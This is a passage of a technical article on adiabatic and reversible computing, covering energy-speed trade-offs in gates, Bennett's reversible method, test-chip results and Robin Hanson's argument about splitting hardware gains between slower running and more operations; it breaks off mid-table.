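Designers can trade a gate's speed for lower energy waste in two ways. They can lower the supply voltage, which slows the gate and weakens its signals. This is routine in ordinary chips but soon reaches a limit. They can also build gates that charge and discharge their wires gradually and return most of the signal energy to the power supply. This could in principle save far more, but it needs a different kind of logic and power supply.

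### Lowering the voltage

An ordinary gate turns ½CV² of energy into heat at each transition, where C is the capacitance it switches and V is the voltage, so the energy falls with the square of the voltage. Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing* (2005) calculates that the drop in logic voltages from 5 volts to about 1 volt cut this energy about 25-fold. A lower voltage also slows the gate, because its transistors pass less current. Well above the threshold voltage, speed falls roughly in proportion to voltage, so energy per operation rises roughly as the square of speed. A chip that runs at 80 percent of its normal speed and voltage uses 64 percent as much energy per operation.

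This relation fails as the supply voltage V approaches the threshold voltage V_t. Engineers often approximate the current through a short transistor as proportional to (V − V_t)^1.3. The gate's speed is then proportional to that current divided by V, since a lower voltage also means less charge to move. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, and everything relative to a 1-volt supply, the results are:

| Supply voltage | Speed | Energy per transition | Square of speed |
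|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Lowering the voltage from 1.0 to 0.8 volts reduces speed by a fifth and energy use by over a third. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 volts also saves about a third of the energy used at 0.5 volts, but it halves the speed.

Below the threshold voltage, a transistor's current falls about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the voltage is lowered. Going from 0.3 to 0.2 volts would save 56 percent of the switching energy, but each operation would take roughly ten times as long, and the gate would leak throughout. At some voltage the extra leakage outweighs the saving, and slowing the gate further wastes energy. The 25-fold gain that Frank and Edwards calculated for very slow ordinary gates is therefore probably close to the most that lowering the voltage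 can achieve.

### Charging a wire gradually

An ordinary gate loses ½CV² when it charges a wire because it connects the uncharged wire to the full supply voltage, so the charge drops through an average of V/2 on its way to the wire. The transistor's resistance doesn't change this loss, because a lower resistance gives a larger current for a shorter time.

The drop would be much smaller if the supply started at zero and rose slowly, with the wire's voltage following just behind. This is adiabatic switching. Suppose the supply rises steadily from 0 to V over a time T, through a transistor of resistance R:

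1. A charge of CV flows in time T, so the current is I = CV/T.
2. This current heats the transistor at a rate of I²R.
3. Over the whole time T, the heat is

$$E = I^2RT = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2$$

RC is roughly the time the wire would take to charge from a fixed supply. The formula holds only if T is much longer than this, because the current needs a few multiples of RC to settle. Dividing the result by ½CV², the energy an ordinary gate wastes, gives 2RC/T. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) derives the same ratio. If T is 100 times RC, the gate wastes one fiftieth as much energy as an ordinary one.

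For example, a resistance of 10,000 ohms and a capacitance of one femtofarad give an RC of 10 picoseconds, so T is one nanosecond. At 1 volt, charging the wire wastes 10⁻¹⁷ joules instead of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. The wire discharges as the supply voltage falls gradually back to zero, returning the charge to the supply with the same small loss. According to *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026), the full cycle wastes 2(RC/T)CV², while an ordinary gate wastes CV², so the saving is still fiftyfold.

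Doubling T halves the energy and also halves the speed, which gives the general form

$$\text{energy per operation} = a \times \text{speed}$$

where a is the dissipation coefficient. Suppose each operation takes four periods of length T, in which the supply rises, holds, falls and waits. The speed s is then 1/(4T), and a is 8RC²V². The gate in the example wastes 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation at 250 megahertz and half as much at 125 megahertz.

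When a gate runs more slowly, its power falls faster than its energy per operation, because it also does fewer operations per second. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use by a factor of four. That factor refers to the energy used per second; the energy per operation is halved.

Frank estimated the coefficient for several systems. Copying DNA in cells wastes about 40 kT per step at 1,000 steps per second, or about 1 electronvolt (eV) per kilohertz. Frank's estimate was 0.77 eV per kilohertz for a chip technology with 0.5-micrometre features, and 0.003 eV per kilohertz for a later 0.18-micrometre technology with a better circuit style. Even with the later technology, an operation would use less than the Landauer limit only at speeds below about 6 kilohertz. Frank also listed proposed devices with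 coefficients 10⁵ to 10¹² times lower than transistors', though most existed only in theory or as laboratory experiments.

### Leakage and the slowest useful speed

Gates made of transistors reach another limit before they get that slow. Because of leakage, a transistor that is off behaves like a very high resistance, R_off. During a ramp of length T it leaks about V²T/R_off of energy, which grows as the gate slows down. Adding the two losses gives

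$$E = \frac{RC}{T}\,CV^2 + \frac{V^2T}{R_{\text{off}}}$$

The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = RC × √(R_off/R). The energy lost is then smaller than ½CV² by a factor of √(R_off/R)/4. If the off resistance is a million times the on resistance, the best T is 1,000 times RC, and the loss is 250 times smaller. Hacker News commenter colanderman gives the square root of the on/off ratio as a rule of thumb for the maximum saving, which is four times this result.

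The example gate would waste 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at this point, which is still about 700 times the Landauer limit. At lower speeds it would waste more. Energy per operation is therefore proportional to speed only for switching times between a few times RC and several hundred times RC. Better switches would widen this range, and so would a higher threshold voltage, which reduces leakage but raises the on resistance.

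An energy figure for an adiabatic circuit also means little without the speed at which the circuit ran. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on designing such circuits automatically, points out that slowing any of them down makes it look more efficient.

### Why the logic has to be reversible

Łukowski and colleagues give two rules for adiabatic circuits. A transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it or turn off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule wastes a fixed amount of energy, proportional to CV², however slowly the supply changes.

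The first rule is the reason for reversible logic. To discharge a wire gradually, the circuit has to connect it to a supply that starts at the same voltage, which is V if the wire holds a 1 and zero if it holds a 0. If the circuit connects the wrong supply, the full voltage appears across a transistor and the signal energy becomes heat. So to set the switches correctly, some other part of the circuit must still hold the bit or enough information to work it out. An ordinary AND gate that has lost its inputs does not meet this condition.

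A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again returns the third bit to 0. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) cites a result that, given some spare bits, Toffoli gates and similar ones can compute any reversible function with only a constant factor more gates than ordinary circuits need.

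Frank (2020) shows that a gate needs to be reversible only for the inputs that can actually occur. For example, copying a bit into a memory cell destroys information if the cell might already hold something, but not if the cell is always empty beforehand. In that case, undoing the copy empties the cell again. Gates that meet this weaker condition are often easier to build than fully reversible ones.

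### Bennett's method

A computer made of reversible gates still has to get rid of its intermediate results. In 1973, Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to do this without erasing them. The machine computes forwards and keeps every intermediate result, copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the computation backwards. The backward run returns the working memory to its blank state, leaving only the original input and the answer.

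This doubles the number of steps, and the memory it needs grows with the length of the computation. A processor that overwrites 64 bits a billion times a second would fill 8 gigabytes of memory every second until it started to run backwards.

Bennett continued to improve the method, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* The version he published in 1989 saves memory by storing only occasional checkpoints, which are copies of the machine's complete state. Moving two checkpoints ahead takes three steps: the machine computes the first checkpoint, computes the second from it, then undoes the first. Replacing each step with a three-step sequence of the same kind doubles the distance again and triples the number of steps.

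Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, give the general formula. With h levels and k segments at each level, the method covers kʰ segments in (2k − 1)ʰ moves and needs h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. For a computation of 1,024 segments, the choices include:

| Segments per level | Levels | Checkpoints stored | Moves | Moves per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
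| 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 2,047 | 2 |
| 32 | 2 | 63 | 3,969 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16,807 | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 59,049 | 58 |

### Is the overhead only logarithmic?

In *Slowing Computer Gains*, Hanson assumes that reversible computing has only a logarithmic overhead, which would be small even for very long computations. But Bennett's method does not keep the overheads in both time and memory logarithmic. In the last row of the table, memory grows logarithmically, with one more checkpoint each time the computation doubles in length, but the number of moves per segment grows by half with each doubling, which is much faster than logarithmic. In the first row, the time only doubles, but the memory grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

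Demaine and colleagues describe the memory overhead as quadratic in the worst case. This is consistent with a factor logarithmic in the number of steps, because a machine with S bits of memory can go through up to 2^S states before repeating itself. The logarithm can therefore be as large as S, and multiplying the memory by S gives S². Another general method needs almost no extra memory but can take exponentially longer, and later work found compromises between the two.

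These results cover the conversion of an arbitrary program. A programmer who knows what the program does can often do better, as Demaine and colleagues show by comparing reversible and ordinary versions of standard algorithms:

- **Searching a network outwards from one point.** The reversible version needs the same time and memory, apart from constant factors, and erases nothing.
- **Finding the shortest path between every pair of V points, by the Floyd–Warshall method.** The reversible version takes about as long, but its memory grows as V³ instead of V².
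- **Finding the same paths by a method based on matrix multiplication.** A fully reversible version needs more memory by a factor of log V. A partly reversible version needs no more time or memory than usual, apart from constant factors, and erases fewer bits by a factor of V.

For a network of 1,000 points, the partly reversible version cuts erasures roughly a thousandfold. So Hanson's assumption is too pessimistic for some programs and too optimistic for others. If the overhead is a constant factor, reversible computing needs more resources, but energy per operation still falls in the same way as gates slow down. If the overhead grows with the length of the computation, it can cancel the saving. Demaine and colleagues also count only the bits erased and treat reversible steps as free, which is a good approximation only when the machine runs very slowly.

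### When it is cheaper to erase

Thumann and Soloveichik also count the energy used by reversible steps. They consider a sequential computation on a machine that can store a limited number of checkpoints. The machine can compute a checkpoint from the one before it, undo that computation, or erase a checkpoint outright. Computing and undoing use the same amount of energy, and erasing uses λ times as much.

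They prove that the schedule using the least energy for a long computation repeats a fully reversible block followed by a single erasure. Longer blocks mean fewer erasures for the same progress, but with limited memory they also require more recomputing. The table shows the best block for a machine with room for eight checkpoints. Energy is in units of one reversible move, and the figures for λ = 50 follow from the paper's recurrence.

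| Price of an erasure (λ) | Best block length | Cost per segment | Cost if it erases every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 50 | 22 | 5.6 | 51 |

If an erasure uses no more energy than a reversible move, it is best to erase every time, and extra memory saves no energy. At λ = 5, the schedule with the fewest erasures can use more energy than the one that erases every checkpoint.

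The last row also shows that the fiftyfold saving from gradual charging shrinks over a full schedule. If discarding a checkpoint takes fifty times as much energy as a reversible move, the best schedule reduces energy use only about ninefold compared with erasing every time, because most of its moves recompute or undo earlier work. More memory or an algorithm designed to be reversible would increase the saving. The model also leaves out the energy needed for clocking, storing bits and moving data around the chip.

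The value of λ depends on speed. Landauer's minimum of kT ln 2 applies only to an infinitely slow erasure. If an erasure lasts a time t, and the device is not too far from equilibrium, the energy is about

$$E_{\text{erase}} = kT\ln 2 + \frac{a}{t}$$

with a constant a that depends on the device. The single-particle experiments fit this formula. If an erasure of a certain length costs twice the minimum, one that lasts ten times as long costs 1.1 times the minimum, and one that lasts a tenth as long costs 11 times. Speed therefore costs energy whether or not the machine erases bits. A slow erasure still costs at least kT ln 2, whereas the cost of a slow reversible step can approach zero.

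Slowing the machine down therefore raises λ and favours longer reversible blocks. In the slow limit, a machine with eight checkpoints would need only one erasure every 64 segments, so the energy it dissipates per segment would fall to 1/64 of the minimum for erasing a checkpoint. A fast machine may waste the least energy by erasing everything, if the speed-dependent part of an erasure dissipates less energy than a reversible move.

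### What test chips have saved

An adiabatic chip needs a power supply whose voltage rises and falls in every cycle and that can take energy back from the chip. Engineers call this supply a power clock. It is usually a resonator, in which energy moves back and forth between an inductor (such as a coil of wire) and the chip's capacitance, as a pendulum's energy moves between height and motion. Any energy the resonator loses reduces the saving.

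In the mid-1980s, Charles Seitz and colleagues at Caltech described circuits that needed only a few large inductors, which could stay off the chip, making test chips easy to build. By the early 1990s, several groups had refined the circuits enough to make any logic fully reversible, and an MIT group later built reversible processors. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercial product.

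Demaine and colleagues report that AMD's processors have used a related idea, a resonant clock network, since 2012, cutting energy use by 24 percent. The network recycles the energy of the clock signal but not that of the logic. The 24 percent may refer to the clock network alone, because a saving that large for the whole processor would be most of the energy its clock normally uses.

Łukowski and colleagues recently simulated adiabatic gates in TSMC's 16 nm process. Their largest savings compared with ordinary CMOS were:

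| Simulated circuit | Clock frequency | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer or NOT gate | 100 MHz | 5.2× |
| AND gate | 100 MHz | 3.7× |
| XOR gate | 100 MHz | 3.6× |
| Multiplier for 2-bit numbers | 100 MHz | 4.9× |
| Comparator for 4-bit numbers | 500 MHz | 2.1× |

These savings are far below what the simple formula predicts. For a gate with an RC of 10 picoseconds, it predicts a 125-fold saving at 100 megahertz, where each ramp lasts about 2.5 nanoseconds. The simulated gates save less because they recover only part of their charge. The transistor that returns the charge turns off when the supply falls below its threshold voltage, and the remaining charge drains to ground in the next cycle. Some charge also reaches the wrong output or gets trapped inside larger gates. Running the gates more slowly does not eliminate these losses.

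The comparison also assumes that the ordinary gates switch in every cycle, as the adiabatic ones do. On a typical chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any cycle. If the ordinary gates used a tenth as much energy, the adiabatic gates would go from a 5.2-fold saving to using nearly twice as much energy as the ordinary ones. Łukowski and colleagues acknowledge that lower activity would reduce the gain. The adiabatic design suits circuits that are busy nearly all the time, such as arrays of multipliers.

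These energy savings exclude what the oscillator that supplies the power clock consumes to keep running. At 0.9 volts and 3 gigahertz, the simulated oscillator used 1.34 milliwatts and could drive about 1,000 gates before its signal became noticeably distorted. That is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per gate in each cycle, or roughly four times what a buffer gate wasted at its best operating point. Łukowski and colleagues had already sized the oscillator's transistors for low energy use, but they suggest that further work could reduce its power, for example by letting the gates' own capacitance replace the oscillator's separate capacitor.

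Vaire's first test chip, Ice River, is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board resonant power supply, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who now works for Vaire, told the magazine that a chip with only one of the two can't reuse a meaningful amount of energy.

The widely reported figure for Ice River is a 50 percent saving. Kahn (2025), in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI*, attributed it to initial tests, but eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit* shows that it came from simulations. Vaire tested the actual chip in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the measured results as energy-recovery factors, where anything above 1 is a net saving compared with driving the circuit with an ordinary square wave:

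| Part of the chip | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |

TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'* reports a saving of around 30 percent, which matches the adder's result. The capacitor array does no computing, so the adder is the better guide. The chip uses a 22 nm process and handles data at 500 megahertz.

These results show a net recovery of energy in a working circuit, but not an advantage over the best ordinary adder. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had focused mostly on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. A second chip is meant to compete on power, performance and area. Rodolfo Rosini, Vaire's chief executive, wrote in Works in Progress that reversible logic's greater complexity offsets some of the energy savings. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026)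 still described Vaire as having a promising component that needed further demonstrations.

Superconducting circuits can switch with much less energy. *An Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron 8-bit Ripple Carry Adder Using Delay-Line Clocking* (Yamae, Takeuchi and Yoshikawa, 2023) describes an adder in a superconducting logic family that changes state gradually. Such circuits run at about 4 kelvin, and Frank estimates that large-scale cooling to that temperature multiplies the energy by 1,000. Their switching energy therefore cannot be compared directly with that of a room-temperature chip.

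### Objections and replies

Gidney (2017), in *Reversible Computation isn't Free*, argues that a reversible computer must use energy beyond its logic to correct errors, move data in and out, and run its supporting hardware. Error correction and data transfer need not use much. The energy for error correction depends on how much noise enters the machine, and a signal energy of 62 kT keeps thermal errors to about one in 10²⁷ operations. A stronger signal wastes relatively little extra energy in an adiabatic circuit, because the circuit recovers most of the signal's energy. Gidney accepts that the energy used for input and output becomes negligible in long computations, though many ordinary tasks move a lot of data for each calculation.

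The supporting hardware is a more serious problem, especially the power clock. DeBenedictis calculated how much energy ordinary metal inductors would waste if they drove a 100-watt chip of one square centimetre at 1 gigahertz. Even if nothing else lost energy, the saving would be at most 6-fold with zigzag inductors and 13-fold with spiral ones. He thinks this explains why research programmes have kept producing test chips that nobody could scale up. Customers rarely abandon an established technology for less than a tenfold improvement, and the inductors alone waste nearly all the energy that a tenfold saving would allow.

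DeBenedictis proposes using a superconducting inductor, which is much more compact because it stores energy in the motion of electrons. In his simulation of a power supply that uses one, only about a thirtieth of the energy entering the logic turned into heat, even though the load on the supply varied with the data. One or two layers of these inductors would be enough for the chips that control quantum computers, which already operate at low temperatures, but a high-end AI chip would need hundreds. He suggests making them with the methods used for stacked flash memory, but nobody has built such a stack.

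Frank replies more generally that there is no known limit to how good a resonator can be. Isolated crystals vibrating in a vacuum lose as little as one part in 10¹⁴ of their energy. That rules out an objection based on fundamental physics, but these crystals do not have to drive billions of gates whose load changes with the data.

A resonator that loses a fixed share of its energy in each swing loses just as much per operation when the clock runs slowly, so the total energy per operation no longer falls in proportion to speed. With inductors that limit the saving to 13-fold, the total saving stays below 13-fold at any speed, even if the gates waste almost nothing. For slower operation to keep saving energy, the power supply has to improve along with the gates.

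## How cheaper gates are split between slower running and more operations

If a gate wastes less energy per operation at lower speeds, the owner can also use cheaper gates to save energy on each operation, by buying more of them and running them all more slowly. Robin Hanson argued in 2013 that computing will eventually work this way, and that it will then improve more slowly than gates do.

### Hanson's argument in words

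The argument in *Slowing Computer Gains*, on Overcoming Bias, has five steps:

1. Around 2035, the energy that an ordinary gate uses per operation stops falling.
2. After that, only reversible designs can lower it. They need somewhat more processors and memory, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the computing time.
3. Reversible gates have to change state gradually, and the energy they waste per operation is then proportional to their speed.
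4. Manufacturers continue to make gates smaller, faster and cheaper.
5. Some of each improvement therefore goes into running gates more slowly, and only the rest into doing more operations.

The overhead in the second step can be much larger than logarithmic for some programs. This matters less if the overhead is a constant factor, because it raises the cost of every operation by the same proportion and doesn't change the rate of progress. An overhead that grew with the length of the computation would also affect the rate if computations kept getting longer.

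The post gives neither a formula nor a figure for the split. Hanson added the formula to *A Future Of Pipes* in November 2013, as part of a short proof. *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy of emulated human brains, or "ems", says that the cost per operation may fall only about half as fast as it otherwise would. The derivation below follows Hanson's proof, but its last step, from the formula to the halving, is a reconstruction.

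### The cheapest speed

In the cost formula R/s + pE, R is the hardware rental of a gate per second, s its speed, p the price of a joule (including cooling) and E the energy per operation. For a gate that switches gradually, E is the dissipation coefficient a times the speed, so

$$\text{cost of one operation} = \frac{R}{s} + p\,a\,s$$

A faster gate spreads its rental over more operations, but each operation wastes more energy. If the two terms are multiplied together, the speed cancels out and the product is always Rpa. Two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. An operation is therefore cheapest at the speed where its rental and its energy cost the same:

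$$s^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{R}{p\,a}} \qquad\qquad \text{lowest cost} = 2\sqrt{R\,p\,a}$$

Hanson does the same calculation for N processors, each running at speed s. They produce a value of Ns at a cost of pN + qNs², where p is the rental per processor and q is the price of energy times the dissipation coefficient. He concludes that half of the budget goes on hardware and half on energy and cooling. (The last line of his proof has C/s where it should have C/V, the cost per unit of value.) Measuring value as Ns treats many slow processors as equal to a few fast ones, and a reader on Overcoming Bias objected that this assumes perfectly parallel work.

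Suppose that an operation costs 1 in rental and 1 in energy, for a total of 2, and that gates then become 100 times cheaper. The new cost depends on how fast the owner runs them:

| Speed | Rental per operation | Energy per operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

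When gates become 100 times cheaper, the cost per operation only halves if they run at the old speed. At a tenth of that speed it falls tenfold, the most it can fall. An owner who spends as much as before then has 100 times as many gates, each running a tenth as fast, and gets ten times as many operations for the same energy bill. The hundredfold gain is thus split evenly between a factor of ten in slower running and a factor of ten in more operations. Running a gate at half or twice the best speed raises the cost per operation by only 25 percent.

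The lowest cost of an operation is proportional to the square root of the rental, R. If the rental halves every two years, the cost halves every four. If the rental falls by 30 percent a year, the cost falls by 16 percent a year.

The same calculation works with the adiabatic gate from the previous section, which wasted 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation at 250 megahertz and so has a coefficient of 8 × 10⁻²⁶ joule-seconds. With electricity at 3 × 10⁻⁸ dollars per joule and a life of 10⁸ seconds, as in the first example of costs, and no other losses:

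| Price of the gate | Best speed | Cost per operation |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ dollars | 2 GHz | 9.8 × 10⁻²⁴ dollars |
| 10⁻⁹ dollars | 65 MHz | 3.1 × 10⁻²⁵ dollars |

Making an adiabatic gate 1,000 times cheaper makes an operation 32 times cheaper if the gate runs at the best speed. With the ordinary gate in the first example, the same fall in price made an operation less than eight times cheaper, and even free gates would have lowered the cost very little further. Energy becomes nearly the whole budget of an ordinary gate as the gate gets cheaper, but it stays at half the budget of an adiabatic gate run at the best speed.

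### When power is fixed

Many computers have a limit on power rather than a price for it, because of a battery, a cooling system or a connection to the grid. A gate that wastes as joules per operation and does s operations per second uses as² watts. N such gates with a total power of P can run at a speed of √(P/Na), so

$$\text{throughput} = N s = \sqrt{\frac{N P}{a}}$$

When a gate's power use falls with the square of its speed, throughput at a fixed total power grows as the square root of the number of gates, whatever the gates cost. Four times as many gates can each run at half the speed on a quarter of the power, and together they do twice as many operations. For ordinary gates at a fixed voltage, throughput is P/E (total power divided by energy per operation) however many gates there are, so adding gates to a chip that has reached its power limit doesn't increase its throughput.

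DeBenedictis (2014), in *A different way to formulate computing*, calls this rule optimal adiabatic scaling. He contrasts it with the older ways of improving chips, which stop increasing throughput once capacitance and voltage stop falling. Under his rule, throughput keeps growing at a fixed capacitance and voltage as long as the number of devices grows.

In the talk *Scaling Beyond Moore's Law with Processor-In-Memory-and-Storage (PIMS)*, DeBenedictis (2015) presents the choice as an offer from a chip vendor. A customer who pays $20 for a chip can now get four times as many devices for the same price. Under the rule, the customer should accept the offer and halve the clock rate.

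The talk also has a cost model much like Hanson's, based on a suggestion by David Frank of IBM that the cost of a computer should include its purchase and its energy. The model divides the number of operations a chip does in its lifetime by the sum of the two costs, and assumes that the purchase cost halves every three years. The best clock rate then halves, and operations per dollar double, every six years. Between 2014 and 2046, the end points of DeBenedictis's chart, devices would become about 1,600 times cheaper and operations about 40 times cheaper.

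DeBenedictis also uses the model to explain why clock speeds stalled. Until about 2003, chips cost much more to buy than to power, so raising the clock speed made economic sense. After that, clock speeds had passed the optimum, so the industry moved to several slower cores. The model gets the direction of this change right, but it assumes adiabatic circuits, which those processors did not use. Their energy per operation depended on speed mainly through the supply voltage, and the limit of air cooling would have stopped clock speeds from rising whatever electricity cost.

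In the very long run, a fixed supply of power may be a better assumption about computing than fixed prices. *The Age of Em* cites an estimate by Robert Freitas that fast nanotechnological hardware would use about 10 watts per cubic centimetre. A city of such machines, 100 metres tall and 10 kilometres on each side, could use all the sunlight that reaches Earth. If matter for gates is that plentiful compared with energy, most gates should run far below their top speed.

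### When the rate is not half

The lowest cost, 2√(Rpa), is proportional to the square root of each of the rental, the price of energy and the dissipation coefficient. Progress slows to half its former rate only if the rental falls while the other two stay constant.

| What falls 100-fold | Best speed | Cost of an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | 10 times lower | 10 times lower |
| Dissipation coefficient | 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
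| Price of energy | 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| Rental and dissipation coefficient | unchanged | 100 times lower |

The last row requires no loss of speed. The annual rate of decline (on a logarithmic scale) is half the sum of the three separate rates, so there is no split whenever the dissipation coefficient falls as fast as the rental.

Changes in the price of energy are unlikely to make operations much cheaper. *The Age of Em* notes that energy and cooling have historically become cheaper much more slowly than computer hardware. If the rental fell by 20 percent a year and the price of energy by 2 percent, an operation would get cheaper by 11.5 percent a year, compared with 10.6 percent if the price of energy stayed the same.

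The dissipation coefficient is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument, because it has fallen quickly in the past. Frank estimated that it was about 250 times lower for a 0.18-micrometre technology than for a 0.5-micrometre one he had assessed in 1998. Much of this drop came from shrinking. The coefficient is proportional to a transistor's resistance, the square of the capacitance it drives and the square of the voltage. Under Dennard's rules, resistance stays the same while capacitance and voltage both fall in proportion to size, so the coefficient falls with the fourth power of size. Shrinking from 0.5 to 0.18 micrometres therefore accounts for a factor of about 60. A better circuit style presumably accounts for most of the remaining factor of four.

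With shrinking of that kind, each node would halve the rental and cut the coefficient to a quarter, making an operation 2.8 times cheaper. The cost of an adiabatic operation would then fall faster than the cost of a gate, rather than half as fast. Hanson's post attributes the gains to be split to gates that are smaller and faster as well as cheaper, but smaller gates would normally have a lower coefficient too. His result fits best where gates become cheaper but keep the same size, voltage and transistors. Even then, a new kind of switch could lower the coefficient abruptly. A switch with a coefficient 10⁵ times lower, the bottom of the range that Frank lists for proposed devices, would make operations about 300 times cheaper at the same rental, if it could run 300 times faster.

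The result also depends on how steeply energy rises with speed. If the energy per operation is proportional to sⁿ, the cost is R/s + pasⁿ. At the best speed, energy accounts for 1/(n + 1) of the cost, and the cost is proportional to R raised to the power n/(n + 1). A hundredfold fall in the rental then has these effects:

| Energy rises as | Best speed falls | Cost of an operation falls | Energy's share of cost |
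|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of speed (n = ½) | 21.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 2/3 |
| Speed (n = 1) | 10-fold | 10-fold | 1/2 |
| Square of speed (n = 2) | 4.6-fold | 21.5-fold | 1/3 |

The owner benefits more from a steeper law, because a small reduction in speed then saves a lot of energy and leaves more of the gain for extra operations. With n = 2, progress runs at two thirds of its former rate. Ordinary chips roughly follow this law when designers lower the supply voltage, so a mild version of Hanson's split already applies to them. However, the square law holds only down to a little over half of normal speed. Since the best speed falls with the cube root of the rental, it would reach that limit once gates were about six times cheaper.

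Ray and Crutchfield hope to escape the trade-off with momentum computing, a proposal for reversible operations that would not have to be slow. In a Scientific American article about the proposal, Michael Frank said the conventional wisdom about reversible computing had long been that energy is proportional to speed. If gates could run at full speed and still waste very little energy, the whole benefit of cheaper gates could go to more operations, until the remaining energy dominated the cost.

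### Losses that slower running cannot remove

Leakage changes the formula in a simple way. If a gate leaks L watts, its owner pays pL for every second on top of the rental. The cost of an operation becomes

$$\frac{R + pL}{s} + p\,a\,s \qquad \text{with a minimum of} \qquad 2\sqrt{(R+pL)\,p\,a}$$

As gates get cheaper, this approaches a floor of 2p√(La), which an operation would cost even if gates were free.

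The example gate soon comes close to this floor. Its transistors have an off resistance a million times their on resistance of 10,000 ohms, so at 1 volt it leaks about 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Over a life of 10⁸ seconds, the leaked electricity costs about 0.3 billionths of a dollar. Once the gate costs less than that, leakage is the larger expense. When the gate costs a billionth of a dollar, an operation costs 3.5 × 10⁻²⁵ dollars with leakage included, and the floor is 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵ dollars. Making the gate cheaper still could only halve the cost of an operation. A transistor with less leakage would lower the floor, but only in proportion to the square root of the leakage.

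Other losses add a fixed amount of energy to each operation. An operation that discards its result instead of reversing it wastes the signal energy, at any speed. The power clock loses some energy in every cycle as well. For the example gate, which switches one femtofarad at 1 volt, the amounts are roughly:

| Source of loss | Energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Leakage and gradual charging together, at their minimum | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
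| One operation in 100 discarding its signal | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Power clock whose inductors limit savings to 13-fold | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules |

The last row uses DeBenedictis's limit for the better kind of ordinary metal inductor. With that power clock, running the gate below about 1 gigahertz saves little, because the clock wastes more energy than the gate. The best speed for the gate costing a billionth of a dollar was 65 megahertz, so the clock would take away most of the benefit of slowing down. The gains from cheaper gates would then shrink quickly, as they do for ordinary chips.

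### Two attempts to put numbers on the gain

Michael Frank has worked on the same optimisation for over two decades. In a talk on designing computers from nanometre-scale parts, Frank (2003) proposed judging every design by its total cost. Theories of computational complexity mostly count time or the amount of hardware. Frank added costs proportional to hardware multiplied by time, such as the purchase price spread over a machine's life, and costs proportional to energy. The latter include losses from adiabatic switching and from erasing bits, both of which may vary independently of hardware multiplied by time.

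He then compared the best reversible and the best ordinary computer for each year up to about 2060. The model included the algorithmic overhead of reversible logic, imperfect resonators, delays in communication between processors and a limit on heat flow. For each year it chose how fast to run the gates and how reversible to make them. Some of its inputs were:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the computer | $1,000 |
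| Useful life | 3 years |
| Maximum power | 100 watts |
| Maximum heat flow | 100 watts per square centimetre |
| Leakage per device | about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts |

Reversible computers were projected to do about 1,000 times as many operations per dollar as ordinary ones by mid-century in the worst case, and about 100,000 times as many in the best case. Frank later noted that in these analyses the advantage generally grows only as a square root, a cube root or a similar power of the quantities that improve. Hanson's square root is one example.

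The result depends heavily on the leakage assumption. Frank described it as arbitrary but achievable with 2003 technology, and warned that the advantage would vanish if leakage did not fall. The assumed leakage is about 24 million times lower than that of the example gate above, which has a fairly ordinary ratio of on to off resistance. His model also assumed that the cost per device would fall as in Moore's law until devices reached nanometre size, which proved too optimistic.

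The 2023 study by Frank and Edwards relies much less on speculation about future devices. They took transistor data for six generations from the industry's roadmap, covering 2022 to 2037, and calculated how many times per second the gates on a square centimetre could switch under power limits from 0.01 to 100 watts per square centimetre. For each limit, they tried different voltages, turned on fewer gates if leakage would take too much of the power, and chose the frequency that used up the remaining power.

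They allowed leakage to take 10 percent of the power in ordinary logic but 50 percent in adiabatic logic. An adiabatic gate wastes the least energy per operation at 50 percent, where leakage equals the loss from switching.

These are the results for the end of the roadmap at 0.01 watts per chip:

| Type of gate | Energy per switching event | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal voltage | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 1 |
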